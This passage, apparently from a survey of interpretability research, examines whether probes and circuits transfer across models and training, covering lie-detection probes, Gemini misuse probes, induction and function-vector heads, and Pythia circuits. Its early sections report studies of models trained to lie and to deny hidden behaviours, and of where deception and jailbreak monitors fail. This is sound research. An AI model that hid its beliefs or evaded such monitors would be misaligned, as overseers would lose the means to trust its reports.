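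Jayabahu found this pattern in Gemma-2-9B models trained with rewards until they lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained only on questions from allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit when rivals asked. Probes trained on questions from both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, but they had about twice as many training examples, so the improvement may not come entirely from separating the two labels. The result shows that the bit was still readable, but because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have been reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out or believed.

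Aliasing doesn't always produce a reversed score. A probe trained on allies scored 0.815 on a Llama model that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. In another test, Jayabahu applied two probes to the same Llama model under the same prompt, one trained under that prompt and the other under a different one. Both were perfect on held-out ally examples, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 when rivals asked. Someone who retrained the probe for each prompt could easily have mistaken the change in the probe for a change in the model.

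The isolated GPT-2 circuit passed its original test for a similar reason, since the subject was the only repeated name in the original sentences. Properties need not coincide perfectly to cause trouble, either. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on three datasets that set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

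- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the next wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **A character's belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that $7 \times 6 = 13$.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The wrong answer has them, and the right answer doesn't.

All eight probes failed at least one test. They were all linear and differed mainly in their training data, so the data is the most likely cause of the failures. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained another linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests. It may still rely on a fourth property that nobody has yet separated from truth.

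### Trained lies and broader training data

A probe that detects prompted lies may also miss lies a model learned through training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it when asked. For example, one kind of model assumed the user was female and chose French word endings accordingly, but said it had no information about the user's gender. The models' written reasoning showed that they held the beliefs they denied.

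The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so chance is 0.5. For a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type, the median fell from 0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell to 0.52 on lies they were trained to tell. For a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The researchers had trained new probes for every model, so outdated probes did not cause the drop. The threshold was part of the problem, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, which does not depend on a threshold.

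The cause of the poor scores also differed between the probes. When the researchers used a prompt instead of extra training to make the model keep the same gender secret, the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe still scored close to chance, so it seems to have struggled with this kind of lie regardless of how the model was made to tell it. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that the extra training caused its decline.

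Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later obtained much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 families of data, including deception games, pressure to lie and false reports about tool use. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting when AI agents were pursuing a hidden side task, slightly better than language models that monitored the agents' actions. It did better on larger models. Their probes also worked well in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues had found little signal, although nearly all the lies they were trained on contradicted something stated in the conversation.

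This is good evidence that probes can transfer, but it doesn't show how much the variety of data contributed. The best probe was a small transformer that read activations from many tokens and six layers, so it could use much more information than a linear probe. Performance improved as the team added training examples, but every training set in that comparison included all 28 families. The probes also had some help from people who knew what they had to detect. In one environment, the researchers asked the agent about "a hidden side task" because more general questions caused false alarms in long sessions.

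### Probes in deployed systems

Google has used probes in its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect misuse by people rather than deception by the model, but they must also work on unfamiliar inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports how often different probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash missed an attack. None of the probes in this table was trained on very long texts.

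| Attacks missed | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Attention probe | Probe selected for further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long texts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Short requests with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Requests disguised as part of a story | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% |

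Long texts hurt the linear probe most. It averages its score over every token, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a text of 900,000 contributes about 0.01% of the average. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but in very long texts the harmless tokens together still outweighed the request. The selected probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't lower the score.

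Taking the highest score can cause the opposite error, because a longer text is more likely to contain a high score by chance. One probe that used the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long texts. An attention probe trained on long texts also worked well, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources.

The other changes were harder to handle. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the conversations that turned harmful gradually, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed more than two fifths of the requests disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 21% of these disguised requests, so some of the difficulty lies in the requests themselves. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest overall error by using the probe for clear cases and sending the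 uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model.

Developers also update the models their probes monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often makes an unchanged probe unreliable, while storing the model's weights at lower precision mostly does not. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that the old threshold can fail after an update even when the probe still ranks prompts well, so an AUROC check may not reveal the damage.

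## Induction heads as the explanation of few-shot learning

Developers can retrain a probe for each new model, but a general claim about how language models work has to hold without such adjustment. One of the best-known general claims concerns few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a model can answer "slow" without any change to its weights or any instruction to give opposites. Many researchers came to believe that induction heads were the main cause of this ability. These heads appear in models of very different sizes, but later experiments suggest that larger models depend mainly on other heads for few-shot tasks.

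### How an induction head continues a repeated sequence

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A now occurs again, an induction head makes B more likely. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The position of B now carries the information that A came just before.
2. At the second A, the induction head looks for a position that carries this information. It finds B and raises B's probability.

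After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the pair of attention heads would favour "sat", then "on", and so on. A one-layer model can't do this, because a head can't tell which token preceded "sat" unless a head in an earlier layer has copied that information to the position of "sat".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) identifies induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it. A head qualifies if, during the copy, it attends to the token that followed the current one in the original sequence and raises that token's probability. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the copy from phrases it learned in training.

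### The link to in-context learning

In-context learning is the use of earlier text to improve later predictions without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing how well a model predicts the 50th and the 500th token of a text:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as $L_{50} - L_{500}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss at token $n$, the negative log-probability the model gave to the correct token. The paper tracks this difference through the training of 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, it rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly the third and fifth billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads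 formed in the same short window.

The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from induction heads. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at completing "Dursley" after the name had already occurred. But they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. To test whether this was a coincidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could do the work of two. Each head normally compares the current token with a key $k_j$ for each earlier position $j$. In the changed version, it used a mixture of that key and the one before it:

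$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

where training sets the number $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. One-layer models of this kind did develop in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier than usual.

The most direct evidence came from ablating, or removing, induction heads. In small models made only of attention heads, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. It also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, the blocks in ordinary transformers that process each position separately. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" treats this second result as only suggestive evidence that the heads were the main cause, because some in-context learning could come from attention heads and MLPs working together.

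They had no ablations at all for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each of these, compared with 200 for each small model, so it was harder to tell whether two changes had really happened at the same time. Their own ratings of the evidence reflect this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
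|---|---|---|---|
| They cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

A few heads in the largest model seemed to go beyond literal copying. One matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number stood for a combination such as month and fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same combination. Both heads continued repeated random sequences, so they met the definition of an induction head. These examples make it plausible that induction heads help with few-shot tasks, but they don't show how much of few-shot learning depends on those heads.

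For large models, the argument relied on extrapolation. Large and small models had gone through the same sudden change and looked alike on every measurement, so the simplest assumption was that they shared the same mechanism. Olsson and colleagues cautioned that large models have room for other mechanisms that combine several heads, and that these might form at the same moment. They also thought their claim was safer for the moment of the sudden change than for the end of training, since the mechanism could change while the score stayed constant.

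### How function vector heads carry a task

A rival explanation came from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They looked for heads whose output tells the rest of the model which task to perform, and scored each head as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task, such as giving opposites, and average the head's output at the last token.
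2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task ("hot: short, tall: cold, fast:").
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and see how much more likely the right answer becomes.

For head $a$, with average output $\bar a^t$ on task $t$, and a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ whose right answer is $y$, the score is

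$$S_{\text{FV}}(a \mid \tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^t) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

For example, if the probability of "slow" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. A head's overall score is its average over many prompts and tasks, and the highest-scoring heads are called function vector heads.

A function vector is the sum of certain attention heads' average outputs on one task. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They tested the model on six tasks, including opposites and translation into French, giving it a single word and no examples. Adding the vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only words that the models handled correctly when given ten examples.

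The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the opposite of the word 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. So these heads seem to carry an instruction that works across contexts, unlike the attention head that Quirke tested on addition and subtraction.

### What happened when researchers removed each kind of head

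Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They gave every head a function vector score and an induction score. For the latter they used a random sequence $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by an identical copy $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$, and added up the attention that each token in the copy paid to the token that should come next:

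$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They averaged this over 1,000 sequences and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

The 2% of heads with the highest induction scores were mostly different from the 2% with the highest function vector scores. The two groups had no overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads also had fairly high function vector scores. Removing the strongest induction heads therefore also removes some heads that help represent the task.

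Yin and Steinhardt used 45 tasks, including translation, opposites, capital cities and choosing an item from a list. They used 26 to find the function vector heads for the ablations and the other 19 to test few-shot accuracy, with ten examples in every prompt. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages.

At first they removed the heads with the highest scores of each type, regardless of their score on the other. Removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the two effects became similar, partly because the two sets overlapped more.

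They then repeated the experiment, but spared the top 2% of function vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy, even though the strongest induction heads were intact.

In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally. This result is hard to interpret because the model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. Its function vector scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function vector heads. If so, their absence may be the only reason the two kinds seemed equally important.

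The comparison also somewhat favors function vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for where they attended in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The advantage can't explain, however, why removing induction heads from the larger models did no more harm than removing random heads.

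### Heads that changed roles during training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads near step 16,000. Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function vector scores kept rising until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, but kept improving long afterwards.

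With only eight checkpoints, these timings are approximate, and they depend on how the model was trained. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that training on longer contexts delays induction heads, and other types of head in Pythia models appear at different points in training.

Many function vector heads started out as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Later, their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function vector head to an induction head. An accurate label given to one of these heads at step 1,000 would therefore be wrong for the finished model.

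They offer two possible explanations:

- **Induction comes first.** Induction is simpler to learn and helps the model develop the more effective function vector mechanism, which then replaces it. This fits the order of events and explains why no head changed back. But it doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.
- **Some heads do both.** A function vector head might combine induction with something else, and its induction score might fall only because its attention is now divided between several jobs. This explains why the two scores are related. But if the combination were essential, function vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, and removing those still did a lot of harm.

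They favour the first explanation but call it a conjecture. One could test it by suppressing induction heads during training and seeing whether function vector heads still develop.

### Why the earlier conclusion did not carry over

Moving to larger models only partly explains why the conclusions differ. Yin and Steinhardt give three causes and consider the choice of measure the most important.

The earlier study measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and the later one measured accuracy on few-shot tasks. Researchers call both "in-context learning", but the two depend on different heads. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got bigger. Removing function vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. In the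 notation used earlier, $F$ had changed between the studies, so their results could differ even in the same model at the same checkpoint.

Olsson and colleagues had explained which measure they were using, and said only that it correlates with few-shot performance on average. They also found that this measure, a difference in loss, was almost the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, because most of the larger model's advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. Few-shot ability generally improves with size, so a measure that barely changes with size can't be tracking it closely.

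The second cause is that the two kinds of head overlap. Earlier ablations reduced few-shot accuracy by removing induction heads, but some of those heads probably also acted as function vector heads. If so, the researchers measured the damage correctly but attributed it to the wrong property. This mistake could happen within a single model, and repeating the same ablation in other models would not have revealed it.

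Only the third cause, scale, is a failure of the stationarity assumption. Function vector heads mattered more relative to induction heads as models got bigger, even when few-shot accuracy was the measure and overlapping heads were left intact. Yin and Steinhardt take this as evidence against strong versions of the universality hypothesis.

But size may not be the only cause of this trend. Function vector scores themselves did not rise steadily with size. They were highest in the Pythia models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, whose heads use longer vectors than those of other models of similar size. The low scores in Llama 2 may also reflect its architecture. Separating these influences would require models that differ only in size.

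### Other models and other tasks

The main result has since held in three new models. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters and two variants on the same 100 billion tokens. One variant started with four layers and grew by copying blocks of layers, and the other ran one block of eight layers twice. In all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the loss difference more.

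The balance between the two kinds of head still varied. When Kapl and colleagues removed a large share of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in both variants than in the ordinary model. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads came from two heads in the original four layers. How a model gets its depth can therefore change how much it depends on induction, even if the final depth is the same.

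How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences with patterns to learn. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance. Predicting recurring tokens is much closer to what induction heads do than language tasks are, so these results don't contradict the results on language tasks. The experiment also removed every induction head, including any that had a second role.

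Function vector heads don't seem to explain all few-shot learning either. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as $1+1=3$, and found heads that together made the model add one. None of these was a function vector head. Similar groups of heads appeared in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although part of the mechanism was weaker in one of them.

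Wang (2026) found in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* that some candidate function vector heads support the right answer and others suppress it. Wang gave three Pythia models examples that followed a hidden rule, such as answering A if two numbers add up to more than 7 and B otherwise. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, though the models were not good at these tasks to begin with. Pythia-410M got only 54.6% right on one task, where guessing would give about 50%.

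On that task, removing the supporting heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.25 nats, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups left it almost unchanged, so if all these heads had only been ablated together, they would have seemed to do nothing. The roles also depended on the task, since one group that suppressed the right answer under a hidden rule supported it when Pythia-410M had to give opposites. Even in one finished model, we can't tell whether a head will help on a new task just from knowing that it is a function vector head.

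### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning can disappear as training continues. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input had eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. The model could copy the right label from the examples, which always included it, or store the labels in its weights, because each character kept the same label throughout training.

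To see which method the model was using, Singh and colleagues gave it images of two characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Memorised labels don't help on this test, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy rose early in training and later declined, but the training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline. An earlier study with the same set-up missed it because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

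Making the models deeper did not reliably prevent the decline. The decline was slower when there were more characters to learn, and it started later when some characters were much more common than others, as words are in language. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it for as long as the experiments lasted. The researchers suspect that the two methods compete for space inside the model, partly because in-context learning faded more slowly in wider models. They suggest induction heads as a possible mechanism for the copying but did not trace the heads involved.

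Kapl and colleagues saw the same rise and decline on this image task. But neither group has shown it in a large language model, and in the Pythia models few-shot accuracy kept rising through training. Still, the result shows that an ability can fade with no sign of it in the loss, so a finding from a middle checkpoint may not apply to the final one.

Biderman and colleagues count induction heads as a success for the study of training, and argue that we can be confident in a link that holds throughout training and across different settings. They describe the later work as showing that models rely less on induction heads as they memorise each task in their weights. That is close to what happened with the handwritten characters, but Yin and Steinhardt did not test memorisation. In their account, the model still learns the task from the prompt but uses different heads. The link between induction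 heads and better predictions late in a text has held up best. For few-shot learning, following the heads through training showed that many had changed roles, which could not have been seen from the finished models alone.

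## Pythia circuits followed across training and model size

Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints per model and saw attention heads change roles. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed models from the same family through as many as 154 checkpoints. They found that heads often change roles while the procedure they jointly carry out stays much the same. Their study is the strongest evidence so far that a circuit found in one small, fully trained model can also describe earlier checkpoints and larger models.

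### The Pythia suite

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a family of models for research on training and model size. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with two models of each size. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on the same collection without near-duplicates. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, for a total of 300 billion tokens at about 2.1 million per step.

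Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. One was saved before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Of the other public model families compared, the one with the most checkpoints had 30.

By step 5,000, the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters have trained on the same amount of the same text, so a difference between them at that step can't come from the data. Size may not be the only cause, though, because the smaller models have higher learning rates and the shape of the network varies. For example, the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, while the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers with 8 heads each.

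The original suite has only one seed per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more seeds for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, varying both the initial weights and the order of the training text. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the largest models, whose loss spiked during training. But equally accurate models often gave different answers. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

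### Four tasks at every size

Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks simple enough for small models:

- **Indirect objects.** Name the right person in the sentences about John and Mary.
- **Greater-than.** Continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Gendered pronouns.** Continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".
- **Subject-verb agreement.** Continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is".

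"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" measured the performance of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. For models with up to 2.8 billion, it also used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to search for a circuit at every checkpoint, and kept the smallest one found that reached at least 80% of the full model's performance.

All the models except the smallest reached about the same performance on each task, after training on a similar amount of text. Beyond a certain size, bigger models learned no faster. On the indirect object task, models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the two largest learned at about the same rate as the 160-million-parameter model.

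The heads behind these abilities also appeared at similar times. In most model sizes, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and the greater-than ability appeared immediately afterwards. Successor heads, which favour the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", formed at about the same time. Name Mover heads formed between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens, as the models improved on the indirect object task or just before.

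Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn tasks in order of how often the training text requires them. The Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, so they would learn the tasks on the same schedule. If so, the token counts depend partly on the Pile and could change with other training data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares Pythia with models that had other architectures and training text, and offers some evidence that the broad schedule is more general. But it examines the words models predict at each stage, and two models can make the same predictions through different internal mechanisms.

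### Changing heads and a stable algorithm

Individual heads were much less stable than this schedule suggests. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 was taking it on. The model's performance hardly changed, so some mechanism must compensate for such losses, but Tigges and colleagues did not investigate it.

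To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they worked out how the finished Pythia-160M handles indirect objects. They found three stages much like those in GPT-2 small, and for each stage they measured how much of the work the expected heads did:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of the expected heads on the next stage}}{\text{effect of all heads that could influence it}}$$

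| Expected heads | What they should influence |
|---|---|
| Induction and Duplicate Token heads | S-Inhibition heads |
| S-Inhibition heads | Name Mover heads |
| Name Mover and copy suppression heads | The model's preference for the right name |

They calculated the shares for models with between 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, starting at the checkpoint where all the head types were present. They used every later checkpoint for Pythia-160M and about a third of them for the larger models. The share for the last stage was above 70%, and the others were generally above 50%. None of the three changed dramatically when heads gained or lost their roles. The stationarity assumption therefore fails here if $F$ is a list of heads, but roughly holds if $F$ is the sequence of head types.

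The researchers had to classify the heads afresh at each checkpoint, but they used lenient thresholds, which makes this result less strict than it may sound. A head could count as a Name Mover if it copied the name in just over 10% of tests, so it could lose much of its ability and still count. A share of 50% also means that half of the influence on a stage comes from heads with no known role.

All 70 test sentences also followed the standard pattern. The stable shares show that the same types of head feed into one another in the same order, but not that two checkpoints would respond alike to a sentence that mentions Mary twice, the kind that exposed the flaw in the GPT-2 algorithm.

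Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M did not use Duplicate Token heads. Copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that have already occurred, helped the Pythia models by suppressing the wrong name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2 small suppress the right one. This fits Sun and Toneva's finding that Pythia and GPT-2 models handle these sentences differently.

### How circuits grew, and what small models missed

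Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of heads and other components in its circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both indirect objects and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in the range Tigges and colleagues studied, so the three lower correlations could be due to chance. They think the extra heads mostly share existing roles instead of taking on more specialised ones.

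The circuits of larger models also kept more of their components from one checkpoint to the next, but the circuit for gendered pronouns sometimes changed considerably late in training.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that studying a small model can sometimes save the expense of studying a large one. But they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of solutions, and they note that all their models share an architecture and a training recipe. They checked the algorithm's stability on only one of the four tasks.

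Some changes appear only in large models. In the paper introducing Pythia, Biderman and colleagues reported that accuracy began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text, but only after 65,000 steps and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Smaller models largely lacked this dependence, so studying them would not have revealed it.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

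Trott made a similar comparison across seeds, using the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on. For a text of $n$ tokens, Trott scored each head by its average attention to the preceding token:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

Here $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes from token $i$ to token $i-1$. The texts were ten short English stories, and the models were nine seeds of each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), at 16 checkpoints.

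In nearly every model, the highest score began to rise around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all 36 models. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher scores.

The layer in which these heads appeared was less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, there was only a slight tendency towards the middle layers. These heads therefore agree well on Trott's developmental axis of correspondence but poorly on the positional one.

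The timing results look slightly stronger than they are. The curves correlated at 0.99 on average between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes, but any two curves that stay flat and then rise once will correlate highly. Only a few of the checkpoints came after step 1,000. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

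Attention heads that develop on a similar schedule may still differ in what they can do. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott looked for heads that link an ambiguous noun to a clue, the word that settles its meaning, such as "lamb" to "marinated". They then moved the clue further from the noun, as in "tense kind of atmosphere", or used a verb as the clue. The heads in Pythia-14M worked poorly after these changes, while several in Pythia-410M still linked the noun to the clue. Someone who had studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how general these heads can be.

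### The case for universality

The Pythia results support the universality hypothesis in one model family. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out that the hypothesis can mean that two networks produce the same outputs, follow the same steps, represent the same information, or have matching individual components. Tigges and colleagues found evidence that networks follow the same steps. Gurnee and colleagues tested for matching components, a much stricter requirement.

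They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds. For each neuron $i$ in one model, they found the neuron in each other model $m$ whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted a baseline:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture of neurons from one layer. This random baseline matters because arbitrary mixtures can look as meaningful as neurons, as the BERT experiment showed. A neuron counted as universal if $\varrho_i$ exceeded 0.5.

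Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in GPT-2 medium passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 small. Changing the seed is about the smallest possible change to a training run, so models that differ in more ways will probably share even fewer neurons.

The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, another responded to medical text, and another made the model less likely to predict a year. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed such neurons through three checkpoints and found that over 80% of them were still universal at the next checkpoint. Setting universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions far more than zeroing other neurons. If that holds up, a small set of shared neurons may account for much of the models' behavior, but a model probably couldn't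 lose the other 94% or so of its neurons with little effect.

Attention heads show nearly the opposite pattern. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small architectures from different seeds. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were the least stable in most of the deeper models. In later layers, heads that varied more between seeds tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although the correlations were weak.

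Two of their results are more encouraging. Training with a method that handles the penalty on large weights differently made the heads more consistent in deeper models, with almost no loss in performance. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was also much more stable than the heads, so different heads can apparently add up to similar representations.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue much more broadly that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence includes the finding that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same items as similar, even though they are trained on different kinds of data. If they are right, findings about representations should become easier to transfer as models grow.

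Later work has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that larger models can get higher similarity scores because of their size and the way researchers combine scores from many layers. Once these effects are corrected for, convergence in the overall arrangement of items is much weaker, but each item's nearest neighbours still become increasingly similar across models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that some large-scale relationships converge too. The evidence for convergence is weaker on tests that require a closer match in actual distances.

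Some similarity also comes from the architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. High similarity between two trained models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing, unless it is compared with a baseline from untrained models. Even if two models represent the same information, they may compute or use it differently.

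### Pythia compared with Qwen2.5

All of this evidence for stable circuits comes from models with the same basic form of attention. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use a different form. In Pythia, each attention head has its own keys, which help determine where it attends, and its own values, the information it copies from there. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share keys and values, which saves memory. Venkatesh says that most leading deployed models use some form of sharing, so Pythia may be a poor guide to them.

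Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance. Every tested model in the family could recall the facts in the last row.

| Ablations needed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated random tokens | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
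| Factual recall | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

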